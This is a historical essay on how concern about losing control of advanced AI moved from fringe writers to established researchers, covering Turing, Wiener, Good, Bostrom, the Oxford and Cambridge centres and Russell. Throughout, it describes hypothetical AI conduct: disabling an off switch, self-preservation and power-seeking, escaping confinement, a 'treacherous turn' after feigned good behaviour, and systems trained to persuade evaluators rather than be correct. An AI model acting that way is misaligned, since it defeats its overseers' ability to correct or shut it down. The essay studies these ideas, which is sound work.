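# How concern about advanced AI moved from fringe writers to established figures, and whether such a path can be sped up

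## What was the concern, and what counts as acceptance?

The loss-of-control concern is the claim that artificial intelligence (AI) systems more capable than people could pursue aims people cannot correct, with catastrophic results. Most versions involve superintelligence, a system that far outperforms the best humans in virtually all fields of thought. The mathematician Alan Turing made the claim in 1951, before the term "artificial intelligence" existed. For decades afterwards, its advocates argued for it mainly in speculative books, on mailing lists and at small nonprofits. By 2026, Nobel laureates, heads of AI companies and legislators were arguing for it.

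Tracing that change requires a definition of the concern precise enough to recognise when someone voices it, and a rule for deciding when an audience has accepted it.

### The claim in its simplest form

The argument has three parts: someone builds a system capable enough to get its way against opposition, the system's goal differs from what people wanted, and the system has a reason to resist correction. If any one part is missing, most of the danger goes away. For instance, people can fix a capable system with the wrong goal as long as it lets them.

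AI systems can end up with goals their developers did not intend, because developers mostly train them instead of writing out their behaviour line by line. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the evidence by a large group of experts, describes two ways this happens. Researchers trained one agent to collect a coin that always sat in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. In another experiment, feedback on answers made AI systems better at convincing human evaluators that the answers were correct, but no better at giving correct ones.

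An AI can have a reason to resist correction without having a survival instinct. *The Off-Switch Game* (2017) models this as a game between a human, who can press a robot's off switch, and the robot, which can disable the switch. Suppose the robot expects to achieve something worth *u* (more than zero) if it keeps running and nothing if it stops, and the human will press the switch with probability *p*. Leaving the switch alone is then worth (1 − *p*)*u* on average, while disabling it is worth *u*, which is more whenever *p* is above zero. One possible remedy is to make the robot unsure what its plan is worth to the human. If it also takes a press of the switch as evidence that the plan is bad, it can do better by leaving the switch alone.

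Staying switched on is useful for almost any goal, and so are money, computing power and influence. Philosophers call this idea instrumental convergence, and much of the dispute is about how far it applies. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that the leading defences of the idea do not establish a version strong enough to support a forecast of catastrophe. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) similarly argues that the usefulness of self-preservation for many goals does not show that people would find it catastrophically hard to turn a system off. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, finds some truth in the idea but doubts that it predicts much, because it is often impossible to tell which option would give an agent more power without knowing what the agent wants. He makes an exception for agents with a good chance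 of gaining absolute or near-absolute power, which matters because the concern was always about superintelligence.

Official bodies have described the concern in their own words. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, quoted in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), refers to "humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) observes that this wording leaves open the chance of regaining control, while several scientific statements define loss of control by the lack of any clear path to regaining it. This report uses the second, more severe definition.

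### What the concern leaves out

People worry about AI for many other reasons. A hiring program may reject qualified women, a firm may replace its junior staff with software, or a criminal may use a chatbot to write an attack on a hospital's computers. In all of these cases somebody could still switch the system off or change it, but they don't want to, don't notice the problem, or profit from leaving it alone. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* similarly puts misuse in one group, effects on jobs and human autonomy in another, and loss of control among the malfunctions.

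Misuse and loss of control overlap somewhat. The same report notes that a person could deliberately direct a system to undermine human control, which would be both. It also distinguishes "passive" loss of control, in which people hand over so many decisions to AI that their control gradually weakens without any system resisting them.

The separation mainly keeps a history of the concern from counting the wrong evidence. A law against biased hiring software doesn't show that legislators believe machines might escape control, and a poll showing that people fear for their jobs doesn't show that the public believes it.

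### Acceptance, and how to date it

Acceptance here means treating a claim as a legitimate subject for research and policy, which is weaker than agreeing with it. For example, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* has a section on loss of control, but it also records that experts disagree about whether outcomes such as human extinction are plausible. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, a July 2026 statement by Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026), is another example. It lists oversight and loss of control among the subjects most in need of research. More than 100 people from 13 countries contributed to it, including people from AI companies, universities, government institutes and civil society.

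Four audiences can accept the concern, and they need not do so together.

- AI researchers can judge the argument against what they know of the systems. They also have careers in the work that the warning puts in question.
- Prominent scientists outside AI, such as the physicist Stephen Hawking, risk little by speaking but have no special knowledge of the machines.
- Company leaders have the knowledge and a commercial interest that pulls both ways, since a warning invites regulation and also advertises how powerful the product is.
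- Governments and the public form one audience here because elected officials seldom spend effort on a danger that voters have not heard of.

Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* that the claim that AI could cause human extinction circulated among AI researchers for years but was largely absent from the floor of the US Senate.

Three milestones make it possible to compare this warning with warnings about other technologies. The first is the earliest clear public statement that names both the danger and how it would come about. The second is endorsement by leading figures in the relevant field. The third is the first official action, in which a government or regulator explicitly addresses the risk, such as by funding research on it or defining it in a rule. The acceptance lag is the number of years between the first two milestones.

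For AI, the lag between concern and acceptance depends on which start and end points are chosen. It is 72 years from Turing in 1951 to the extinction statement that leading AI scientists signed in 2023. It is 50 years from the statistician I. J. Good's 1965 paper on machines that design better machines to 2015, when Stuart Russell, who co-wrote the field's standard textbook, was already voicing concern. Turing was as established as anyone in computing, so the lag would be zero if the person who states a risk could also endorse it. The endorsement therefore has to come from several other people.

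A long lag does not by itself show that anyone was too slow. In 1970 a computer scientist could accept all of Turing's reasoning and still sensibly work on something else, because no machine of the day came close to posing the problem.

### Why acceptance may not follow the evidence

How quickly people accept a warning depends on more than how quickly the evidence for it grows. Sociologists and legal scholars have described several mechanisms that can make acceptance faster or slower than the growth in evidence.

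Gieryn (1983), in *Boundary-Work and the Demarcation of Science from Non-Science*, studied how scientists decide who counts as one of them. Boundary work is what they do and say to mark some people or claims as outside science, and authority, posts and money depend on the result. His clearest example is phrenology, the doctrine that bumps on the skull reveal a person's character. Until about 1820, its leading spokesmen in Edinburgh, Johann Spurzheim and George Combe, had popular reputations as scientists. The city's anatomists and their allies argued that phrenology was too vague to test, that religious and political ambitions had corrupted it, and that it appealed to popular opinion over the heads of experts. The philosopher William Hamilton challenged Combe to produce one practical anatomist who would stake his reputation on phrenology. Combe replied that the experts had already shown their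 contempt and so could not judge fairly, and he compared himself to Galileo. Edinburgh University denied him its chair of Logic, the School of Arts closed its lecture halls to phrenologists, and he failed to get a phrenological section into the British Association for the Advancement of Science.

The anatomists were right about the bumps, but two of their three complaints, about motives and audience, would have applied equally well to a true claim. Hamilton's challenge is also somewhat circular, because outsiders need an endorsement from experts, who risk their own standing by giving it, in order to be accepted.

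An expert's status may affect whether they take that risk. Middle-status conformity is the tendency of people of middling rank to avoid deviant views more than those at the top or bottom do. In 2001, the sociologists Damon Phillips and Ezra Zuckerman tested the idea in two markets, legal services and investment advice (summarized in Stanford GSB, 2001). Among 516 Silicon Valley law firms over a 50-year period, those at the top and bottom of the hierarchy were the most willing to take up family law, which has less prestige than corporate law. Securities analysts rarely tell clients to sell a stock because they fear losing access to the company's managers. In 1996, fewer than 5 percent of recommendations were to sell, and the highest-ranked and lowest-ranked analysts were the most likely to make them.

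The same reasoning applies to warnings. An independent writer with no university post has no promotion to lose, and one odd opinion will not ruin a laureate's reputation. A young professor who needs good reviews, grants and eventually tenure can gain by fitting in and lose a good deal by sounding like a crank. We should therefore expect outsiders to speak first, people at the very top next, and the middle of the profession last.

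That prediction comes from research on lawyers and stock analysts. In *Middle-status conformity revisited*, Prato, Kypraios and colleagues (2019) point out that Phillips and Zuckerman themselves expected it to hold only where the ranking is fairly stable and people at the bottom have another audience to turn to. Without one, outsiders may conform more in the hope of getting in. Prato and colleagues studied conductors of US symphony orchestras from 1918 to 1969. The middle ranks conformed most among Germans and Austrians, whose origins alone gave them prestige, as the theory predicts, but least among everyone else. Early writers on AI risk had another audience in online readers and donors, so the theory fits them on that count.

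High rank also protects people who deviate in some ways better than in others. In *Betrayal as Market Barrier* (2013), Phillips, Turco and Zuckerman found that elite Boston law firms could take on family law without trouble, but that existing clients strongly disapproved of firms representing plaintiffs in personal injury cases, which they saw as disloyal. A senior scientist on an AI company's payroll who warns against its product is in a similar position. Lichtenberg recounts that Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, left Google in May 2023 to speak freely about risk.

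Once a few eminent people have voiced a concern, others may adopt it for reasons that have little to do with the argument. In a cascade, a belief spreads as people rely more on the visible beliefs of others than on their own evidence. Kuran and Sunstein (1999), in *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation*, distinguish informational cascades, in which people who know little adopt what others seem to believe, from reputational ones, in which people go along to win approval or avoid blame. The two kinds reinforce each other, and constant repetition makes a danger easy to recall, so it seems likely.

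An informational cascade can start from very little evidence. Suppose each person in a queue has one private hint about whether a danger is real, and every hint is equally reliable and a little better than chance. The first two people say publicly that the danger is real. The third has a hint pointing the other way, but two hints outweigh one, so the third sensibly agrees with them. The fourth person and everyone after are in the same position, so a thousand endorsements can rest on the first two hints.

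Kuran and Sunstein's main example is Love Canal, a neighbourhood in Niagara Falls, New York, next to a disused canal where a chemical company had buried more than 21,000 tons of waste. In 1978 frightening newspaper stories and a campaign by a resident, Lois Gibbs, turned local worry into national alarm. President Carter declared an emergency, the government moved hundreds of families, and in 1980 Congress passed the Superfund law, with $1.6 billion to clean up such sites. Scientists who questioned the danger were accused of a cover-up. According to Kuran and Sunstein, later studies never showed that the site had posed a significant risk to anyone.

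Cascades can spread true warnings too, and Kuran and Sunstein grant that such campaigns often alert the public to long-neglected problems. But the size of a cascade is a poor guide to the merit of its warning. When the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from the AI company Anthropic in September 2026 with a warning about superintelligence, his post drew more than 100 million views within days. By Lichtenberg's count, a nearly identical post by Jan Leike, who left OpenAI in 2024, had drawn 6.1 million. The value of a wave of endorsements as evidence depends on how many of the endorsers examined the matter for themselves.

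### Timeline

- 1951: Alan Turing says that people should expect thinking machines to take control at some stage.
- 1960: The mathematician Norbert Wiener warns in the journal *Science* about machines whose purposes differ from ours.
- 1965: I. J. Good describes an "intelligence explosion".
- 2000: Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founds the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence.
- 2000: Bill Joy, co-founder of Sun Microsystems, publishes "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us".
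- 2005: The Future of Humanity Institute opens at Oxford.
- 2012: Cambridge establishes the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk.
- 2014: The philosopher Nick Bostrom publishes *Superintelligence*.
- 2015: AI researchers and others sign an open letter calling for research on robust and beneficial AI.
- March 2023: The Future of Life Institute publishes a letter calling for a pause in training the most advanced systems.
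- May 2023: Geoffrey Hinton leaves Google.
- May 2023: The Center for AI Safety publishes a one-sentence statement on the risk of extinction from AI.
- November 2023: Governments sign a declaration on AI risks at Bletchley Park in Britain.
- 2025: The European Union's Code of Practice defines loss of control.
- October 2025: Nobel laureates and other public figures call for a ban on developing superintelligence.
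- February 2026: The second *International AI Safety Report* appears.
- July 2026: More than 1,100 employees of AI companies ask the US government to support tools for pacing AI development.
- September 2026: US senators of both parties respond within days to Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic.
- September 2026: Anthropic's share prospectus acknowledges possible "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity".

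## Who raised the concern first, and why did AI researchers set it aside?

The first people to argue that computers might escape human control were Turing, Wiener and Good, who were among the most senior figures in the field. A common version of the story instead credits science-fiction writers and self-taught futurists, and has scientists coming round decades later. Writers did raise the concern about machines earlier, before there were computers to write about. The timeline of early arguments in *AI Risk & Opportunity* (lukeprog, 2012) starts with the English author Samuel Butler, who predicted in 1863 that machines would come to hold "the real supremacy over the world" and urged people to destroy every one of them.

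### Turing, Wiener and Good

Turing had worked out the theory of the general-purpose computer before the Second World War. In May 1951 he gave a BBC radio talk, *Can Digital Computers Think?*, mostly to argue that a suitably programmed computer could be called a brain. Near the end, while discussing why people dislike the idea, he warned that if a machine could think, it might think better than we do, "and then where should we be?" Even if people stayed in control by cutting the power at strategic moments, he said, the species would feel humbled. He thought the danger of machines overtaking us was much closer than that of pigs or rats doing so. If it happened at all, it would almost certainly happen within a thousand years, which made it "remote but not astronomically remote". He still favoured going ahead, because trying to build a thinking machine would help people find out how they themselves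 think. In another talk that year, which lukeprog quotes, he told his audience more bluntly to expect the machines to take control at some stage.

Neither talk includes much explanation of why machines would take control. Wiener (1960) described how the danger could arise in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, a *Science* article that began as a lecture at a meeting of the American Association for the Advancement of Science. Wiener was a professor of mathematics at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and had founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines.

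Wiener started from existing programs. Some checkers programs adjusted their strategy by reviewing past games, and after 10 to 20 hours of this they could beat the people who had written them. The programmers no longer understood many of the steps behind the machine's moves. That hardly matters in a board game, but when a machine's actions are fast and irreversible, an off switch doesn't help, because the damage is done before anybody realises they should press it. Wiener wrote that people had therefore better be sure that the purpose they put into the machine is one they "really desire and not merely a colorful imitation of it". A bottle factory programmed for maximum output could bankrupt its owner by making bottles nobody will buy. A machine trained on war games to fight a nuclear war could win on points at the cost of the country's survival.

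Wiener's argument has two of the three parts of the modern one, a capable system and a wrong goal. It lacks the third, a system that resists correction, because people fail to correct Wiener's machine only by being too slow. If the first clear statement of the concern must explain how the danger comes about, Wiener's could count as the first, which makes the lag to the 2023 extinction statement 63 years instead of 72.

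In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) added the idea that each improvement in machine intelligence could lead to further improvement. Good had worked with Turing on German codes at Bletchley Park during the war and would soon become a distinguished professor of statistics at Virginia Tech. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still, leaving human intelligence far behind. People would then never have to invent anything again, as long as the first ultraintelligent machine was "docile enough" to tell them how to control it.

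The documentary film-maker James Barrat, in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*, points out that people who quote this passage often drop the condition that the machine be docile. They also leave out the opening sentence of Good's 1965 paper, where he wrote that human survival depends on building such a machine early.

Good kept returning to the subject. In 1970 he discussed the proposal to switch off the power, in a passage that lukeprog reproduces. He wrote that the machine could recommend who should operate it and see that they were well paid. It could pick older men who would not worry about losing their jobs, and later replace them with robots. This is the missing third part, a machine that acts to keep itself switched on. Good also asked for an association to study the matter, and hoped that people would have thoroughly discussed the safeguards by 1980.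 Nothing much like that association existed until the Singularity Institute, thirty years later.

In 1998 Good wrote biographical notes for an award. In them he said he now suspected that the word "survival" in his old opening sentence should be "extinction", because international competition would keep people from stopping the machines. Nobody read the notes aloud at the ceremony, and Barrat found them only after Good's death, so almost nobody knew that one of the founders of the idea had become so worried about it.

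All three had the standing that later advocates lacked, but it made little difference. None of them built a research programme around the warning, and nobody else took it up. lukeprog's timeline, which he calls incomplete, has three entries between 1970 and 1988: an essay by Julius Lukasiewicz, another paper by Good, and a novel. The novel, *The Adolescence of P1* (1977), is about a program that learns to protect itself and gather resources, then fakes its own death to grow in secret. A fair share of the thinking about the subject in those years appeared in fiction, which later made it easy to treat the whole subject as fiction.

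### Books and essays, 1988 to 2000

Hans Moravec, a leading roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, brought the idea back in *Mind Children* (1988). He granted that intelligent machines "threaten our existence", because even machines no cleverer than people would have enormous advantages in any competition. He wanted to press on anyway, because he thought a virus, an asteroid or the swelling sun would sooner or later destroy any culture that stayed small, and only fast growth gave a culture a chance of lasting forever. He expected human extinction, but the prospect did not trouble him much because he thought of the machines as offspring, as the book's title suggests, and broadly welcomed what would come after humans.

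Vernor Vinge, who taught mathematics at San Diego State University and wrote science fiction, expected much the same thing and feared it. In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), an essay for a NASA-sponsored symposium, he forecast greater-than-human intelligence between 2005 and 2030, followed by a "singularity", a point past which human models of the future stop working. He complained that Good had seen the runaway but had not pursued its most disturbing consequences.

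Vinge considered two obvious safeguards and rejected both. The first was to confine the machine. He compared it to a person locked in a house by captors who think a million times more slowly. Over some years of the prisoner's own time, the prisoner would surely come up with "helpful advice" that happened to set them free. The second was to build rules into the machine's mind. He argued that rules strict enough to be safe would also make the machine less able than one without them, so competition would favour whoever left them out. He thought physical extinction was one possible result, and maybe not the scariest. He did not believe laws could stop any of this, but he put some hope in tools that make people more intelligent.

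The inventor Ray Kurzweil, known for the first reading machine for the blind, was the optimist of the group. He predicted the singularity would come in 2045 and expected people to overcome the limits of their biology (Burden, Clarke and Whittlestone, 2023, *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline*).

Kurzweil's optimism frightened Bill Joy, co-founder and chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems. In *Why the future doesn't need us*, an article for *Wired* magazine, Joy (2000) traced his unease to a conversation with Kurzweil in a hotel bar in the autumn of 1998. Kurzweil gave him part of a forthcoming book. The passage that troubled Joy most described people gradually becoming so dependent on machines that switching them off would amount to suicide, and its author turned out to be Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber. Joy then read a later book by Moravec and felt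 worse. He flew to Los Angeles to consult his friend Danny Hillis, a supercomputer designer, who told him that the changes would come gradually and people would get used to them.

Joy, the chief scientist of a large computer company, argued that robots, engineered organisms and nanotechnology share a danger that bombs lack because they can copy themselves, and he called for giving up some lines of research altogether. The loudest replies came from futurists, who had kept the concern alive until then. Kurzweil (2000) answered in *Promise and Peril* that the technologies were inevitable and that ethical guidelines and oversight were the right response. *Embrace, Don’t Relinquish, the Future* (2000), an essay on the website of the Extropians, a circle of enthusiasts for radical technology, accused Joy of a "public show of ignorance" of earlier thinking about the future.

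Moravec, Vinge, Kurzweil and Joy largely agreed about what was possible, but disagreed about whether it was good and whether anyone could steer it.

### The Singularity Institute changes its mind

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught writer with no degree, co-founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence in 2000. According to Burden and colleagues, its mission was to create safe advanced AI because of the enormous good it could do. Yudkowsky already expected the first self-improving AI to have nearly absolute physical power over the world. He wanted to make it "Friendly", meaning benevolent and able to refine its own notion of benevolence from experience. He later proposed that such a system should carry out what humanity would wish for if we "knew more, thought faster", wherever those wishes agree.

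The institute stopped trying to hasten advanced AI and turned to its dangers, though Burden and colleagues could not establish exactly when. Yudkowsky has since called most of his work from before 2002 obsolete. By 2010, the institute described its job as working out how to make the consequences of an intelligence explosion "good rather than bad" (Yudkowsky, Shulman and colleagues, *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, 2010).

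The turn can be explained without any new forecast. If a very intelligent machine would probably arrive at good aims by itself, delay only means going longer without its help. But if it would keep whatever aims its builders happened to give it, hurrying only brings forward the day when a mistake becomes permanent.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom was reaching similar conclusions in academic papers. In 1998 he argued that superintelligence could arrive within the first third of the twenty-first century. In 2002 he listed badly programmed superintelligence among "existential risks", events that could end humanity or permanently ruin its prospects. His 2003 paper on the ethics of advanced AI contained what became his best-known example, a superintelligence whose goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. It converts the Earth, including its people, into a paperclip factory, and it has a reason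 to stop anyone who interferes because interference would mean fewer paperclips.

Even the obvious fix of giving a machine a limited goal can fail. Burden and colleagues consider a machine told to make exactly one million paperclips and then shut down. It can never be completely certain that it counted correctly, and each recount slightly raises the probability of success, so it has a reason to turn the planet into equipment for counting paperclips.

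Two claims in this work went beyond Wiener and Good. The first is that goals need not improve with intelligence. If intelligence means skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends, it doesn't determine the ends, so a highly intelligent machine can have a stupid goal. Bostrom later named this the orthogonality thesis. The second is that people have to solve the problem of control before building such a machine. Good had half hoped that the machine would tell us how to control it. But a machine with the wrong goal has no reason to give honest advice about this, and once it is more capable than people, they may not get a second attempt.

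Many people found the first claim absurd, and the computer scientist Bill Hibbard explained why in 2006. Yudkowsky had imagined an AI that learns to value smiling human faces, behaves well during development, and later fills the galaxy with tiny smiley faces. *Debunking Fallacies in the Theory of AI Motivation*, a later essay on the dispute, quotes Hibbard's objection that this AI is supposedly intelligent enough to control the galaxy but can't tell a smiley face from a human one. The standard answer is that the machine may know the difference, and know what its makers meant, but still pursue the thing they accidentally rewarded.

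This answer is logically valid, but in 2006 nobody had a system on which to test whether training produces such goals.

### Why most researchers set it aside

Failed forecasts were a large part of why AI researchers set the concern aside. Turing expected that by the end of the century people would struggle to tell a machine's typed answers from a person's. Good thought someone would probably build an ultraintelligent machine before 2000. Vinge himself repeated a jibe from the writer Charles Platt that AI enthusiasts had been making claims like his for thirty years. Funders had twice lost patience with the field, in the 1970s and again in the late 1980s, and the researchers who stayed had learned to promise less. Every forecast of human-level AI that had come due by 2005 had been wrong. That record is a strong reason to doubt predicted dates, but it gives no reason to think a superintelligent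 machine would be safe when it did arrive.

Researchers also had nothing to experiment on. Bart Selman, a computer scientist at Cornell University, recalled in his slides for a talk (*Intelligence Explosion*) that the robots of the period could not really see or hear. Even Stanley, the self-driving car of 2005, "drove around 'blind'". Without a system that had its own goals, nobody could measure whether those goals drifted or whether the machine resisted correction. The early theorists had to guess at the design, and mostly assumed agents that calculate and maximise expected value. Burden and colleagues note that humans, the most generally intelligent species known, do not obviously work that way. Researchers had good reason not to devote their careers to safeguards for an imaginary design, and the fact that Yudkowsky disowned his own early work supports their choice.

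Good had answered part of this in 1970, when he wrote that even if the chance of an early arrival was small, the consequences would be so large that it was not too soon to think about them. But anyone can make the same argument about a sufficiently terrible scenario. Given full weight, the doubts justified keeping the effort small, but not close to zero, since a handful of salaries would have paid for the association Good wanted.

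There is less evidence about incentives. AI researchers depended on grants and public goodwill, and warning people that success might kill them would have put both at risk. This probably had some effect, but nobody measured it at the time. Moravec is a partial counterexample, since he predicted in print that robots would replace humanity and remained a leader in robotics.

The concern was also easy to dismiss because of who was raising it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, the most persistent of them by the 2000s, had no degree, published through his own institute, and wrote about "transhuman" minds and "Friendly" AI, while Vinge wrote novels. Even the astronomer Martin Rees, who took other threats to human survival seriously, placed Vinge and Kurzweil "at the very edge (or even beyond) the visionary fringe" and compared belief in the singularity to belief in the Rapture. The futurists were scornful in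 return, as Joy discovered. Judging a theory by its author's credentials is a sensible way to save time, because most self-taught people with theories about the end of the world are wrong. It failed in this case because Wiener, an eminent mathematician, had already published a version of the concern in *Science* in 1960.

### The AAAI panel

The field's main professional society, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), took up the question in 2008. Its president, Eric Horvitz of Microsoft Research, commissioned a panel on long-term AI futures and chaired it with Selman. AAAI lists 25 panel members, including Tom Mitchell, Andrew Ng, Barbara Grosz, Sebastian Thrun and Margaret Boden, but not Moravec, Vinge, Kurzweil, Bostrom or Yudkowsky. The panel's charge included concerns about "loss of human control of computer-based intelligences" and cited both Good and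 Vinge.

After months of email and phone calls, 19 of the panel's members met in February 2009 at Asilomar in California. They chose the place partly as a symbol, since molecular biologists had met there in 1975 to discuss the risks of recombinant DNA. In their interim report, *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*, Horvitz and Selman (2009) limited the comparison. They wrote that the biologists had faced sudden advances and a recent moratorium, while AI had made steady progress that its own researchers openly called somewhat disappointing, and the sense of urgency came from non-experts.

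Horvitz and Selman reported overall scepticism about an intelligence explosion, a coming singularity, and large-scale loss of control. The group that studied these subjects suggested telling people outside the field about "the low likelihood of the radical outcomes", explaining why scientists felt comfortable, and turning attention to shorter-term challenges. Other groups worked on those challenges, including privacy, criminal use of AI, legal liability for the behaviour of autonomous systems, and machines that display emotions they do not have.

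In the same report, the panel also called for more research on understanding and verifying the behaviour of complex systems, to minimise unexpected outcomes. Some panellists wanted a better definition of "intelligence explosion" and technical work on how likely one was. The panel therefore accepted part of the subject as fit for research, while recommending that scientists reassure the public about the rest.

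The interim report gives no argument for its reassurance. Horvitz and Selman gave no probability or timescale, and did not say where Good's or Vinge's reasoning fails. The closest they came to a reason was the slow pace of progress, which supports "not soon" much better than "unlikely". In 2012 a book about the singularity reprinted the document, still as an interim report.

Part of this episode is well described as boundary work, the practice of marking some people or claims as outside science. Horvitz and Selman attributed the fears to lay people, futurists and science-fiction authors, although the panel's own charge had named a distinguished statistician. They relayed a proposed remedy, which was to educate outsiders. Selman was franker in later slides, writing that the warnings "came from outside AI" and struck the panel as too alarmist and perhaps over-hyped. These objections concern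 the source and tone of the warnings, and Edinburgh's anatomists raised the same kind of objection against the phrenologists.

It does not explain the doubt itself, which had better grounds. The panel did not end the discussion either. Horvitz (2014), in *One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence*, traced his plan for a century of regular reviews of AI to the panel. About five years after Asilomar, Selman reported that a good fraction of AI researchers had changed their minds, mainly because machines had finally begun to see and hear. Better machine vision should not have changed their minds if their scepticism had only been a way of keeping outsiders out.

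## How did the concern gain a footing in universities between 2005 and 2017?

In 2005, the Singularity Institute was almost the only place that would employ someone to study loss of control over AI. By 2017, Oxford, Cambridge and Berkeley all had posts for such work, and papers about it appeared at mainstream AI conferences. The argument changed much less over those years than who made it and how they worded it.

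### The Oxford and Cambridge centres

Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford in 2005 with money from James Martin, an IT entrepreneur who had started writing about the future. According to institute lore, which Ough reports in *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute*, the two men sat next to each other at a university dinner for big donors. Martin gave Oxford more than £70 million that year, its largest gift until then, and a small part of it funded a few people at the institute for three years.

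Academic funders like research that already has prestige, a track record and a home discipline. Sandberg (2024), one of Bostrom's first hires, writes in a final report, *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024*, that the institute had none of these. So the staff began with a subject funders would pay for. Their first major project, with European Union money, was on the ethics of human enhancement, especially ways of improving people's thinking. From November 2005 to July 2007 they produced 40 journal papers, and Sandberg admits they may have done a fair amount of the work to satisfy grants.

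AI gradually became the institute's main subject. In 2009 Bostrom started a book about threats to human survival in general, but the chapter on AI outgrew the rest. The institute held its first conference on AI in January 2011, where Demis Hassabis of the new company DeepMind gave a talk and Bostrom's draft circulated among the attendees. Stuart Armstrong and Daniel Dewey joined the institute in 2011 and 2012 to do technical work. Bostrom also wrote with Yudkowsky, and *The Anti-Catastrophe League* (Ough, 2025) describes their joint work as the point when Yudkowsky's ideas entered academia.

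Cambridge followed in 2012 with the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. Its founders were the philosopher Huw Price, the astronomer Martin Rees and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who supported the Singularity Institute. Rees had earlier placed Vinge and Kurzweil at the edge of the visionary fringe, but he could hold that view and still think the worst dangers deserved a few paid staff. The Oxford institute's administrator, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, became the Cambridge centre's first executive director and apparently did much of the work on the bus between the two cities.

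Academics are more likely to read an argument that comes from a university, even though the affiliation doesn't make the argument stronger. The affiliation also let Bostrom spend five years on what had been one chapter. Sandberg credits much of the institute's success to that kind of patience, and thinks long-term funding with few conditions was worth more than large sums. Staff had no teaching duties. The institute tolerated eccentrics, and Bostrom could take a chance on unusual people because contracts lasted two or three years and only perhaps 30 percent were extended.

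The institute was much worse at being part of a university. Sandberg regrets that its members neglected university politics, misjudged how their messages would sound to other parts of Oxford, and kept an informal structure for too long as the staff grew to about 40. He also blames the philosophy faculty's bureaucracy. Getting one small grant paid into the institute's account took 308 emails. In 2020 the faculty froze the institute's hiring and fundraising, and much of a £13.3 million grant, the largest in the faculty's history when it arrived, stayed unspent. The institute closed on 16 April 2024.

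Nearly all of this comes from the institute's side, because the university gave Ough only a vague statement. The former insiders also disagree with one another. Ó hÉigeartaigh wrote that the institute "constantly incurred heavy costs for being uncooperative". Niel Bowerman, a former assistant director, told Ough that the faculty valued papers in prestigious journals, while the institute valued "cool ideas that could improve the world". The institute became famous under Oxford's name, but it did not win the support of the philosophers who housed it.

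### *Superintelligence*

Bostrom's book, *Superintelligence: Paths, Dangers, Strategies*, came out in 2014. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell and later led the foundation Open Philanthropy, had skimmed it before its release. In Open Philanthropy's *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*, he recalls that the book's message seemed very similar to what the Singularity Institute had been arguing without much success, but clearer and more careful.

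Bostrom took care to separate the argument into parts that could be judged individually. Earlier versions were often tied to a forecast, and readers who doubted the forecast could dismiss the rest. Bostrom described several routes to superintelligence, including writing better programs, copying a human brain in software and improving brains biologically, but his case did not depend on any one of them or on a date. He had already named and defended its two central claims, the orthogonality thesis and instrumental convergence, in a philosophy journal, so critics could now say which one was wrong. He also divided safeguards into those that limit what a machine can do and those that shape its goals, and explained how each could fail. In the book's preface, he conceded that many of its points were probably wrong.

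Bostrom argued against simply waiting to see how machines behave. A weak machine with a bad goal has good reason to behave well, because people would correct it if it didn't. Once it is too strong for them to correct, that reason disappears. Bostrom called this the "treacherous turn", and it means that a long record of good behaviour is weaker evidence than it looks. But it also makes the concern difficult to test, since it is hard to name an observation that would count against the worry.

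The book became a bestseller. Elon Musk and Bill Gates praised it, and Sam Altman, who had just taken over the start-up investor Y Combinator, called it "the best thing I've seen" on the subject.

AI researchers were less receptive. Many dismissed the book as philosophy, with some reason, because its machines were still abstract agents pursuing a goal with great skill. Someone who trained networks to label photographs would have recognised little of their own work in it. But Karnofsky had expected the field to ignore or pan the book, and the reaction was better than that. He did not find the published criticisms compelling. Friends who worked in machine learning gave him the impression that many of the book's points were new to their colleagues, 54 years after Wiener's article in *Science*. This is second-hand evidence from a handful of people, but it suggests that a good number of researchers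 had never come across the argument, rather than having considered and rejected it.

### Stuart Russell and the famous physicists

Earlier advocates had lacked an endorser of Russell's standing. He was a professor at Berkeley and had co-written, with Peter Norvig, a textbook that some 1,200 universities used. In 2013 he raised the subject on a panel at one of the field's main conferences. He wrote, in a passage reproduced in Slate Star Codex's *AI Researchers On AI Risk*, that the field had worked for fifty years on the assumption that more intelligence is always better. He argued that researchers should ask what happens if they succeed. He expected them to end up treating control as a central part of their job, just as nuclear fusion researchers treat containing the reaction.

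His reply to those who thought the danger was centuries off also came from nuclear physics. Less than twenty-four hours after Ernest Rutherford confidently asserted that nobody would ever extract useful energy from atoms, Leo Szilárd thought of the neutron chain reaction. The story shows that an expert can be badly wrong about what is impossible, but not that experts usually are. In AI up to then, mistaken predictions had mostly erred by expecting progress too soon.

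In April 2014 Russell published an article with the physicists Hawking, Max Tegmark of MIT and the Nobel laureate Frank Wilczek. They opened with a new Johnny Depp film about a superintelligent machine. In The Independent's version, *Stephen Hawking*, they wrote that creating AI would be the biggest event in human history and might be the last, unless people learned how to avoid the risks. In the short term AI's effects would depend on who controls it, but "the long-term impact depends on whether it can be controlled at all". If aliens announced that they would arrive in a few decades, the four wrote, humanity would not reply that it would leave the lights on, yet that was more or less how it was treating AI.

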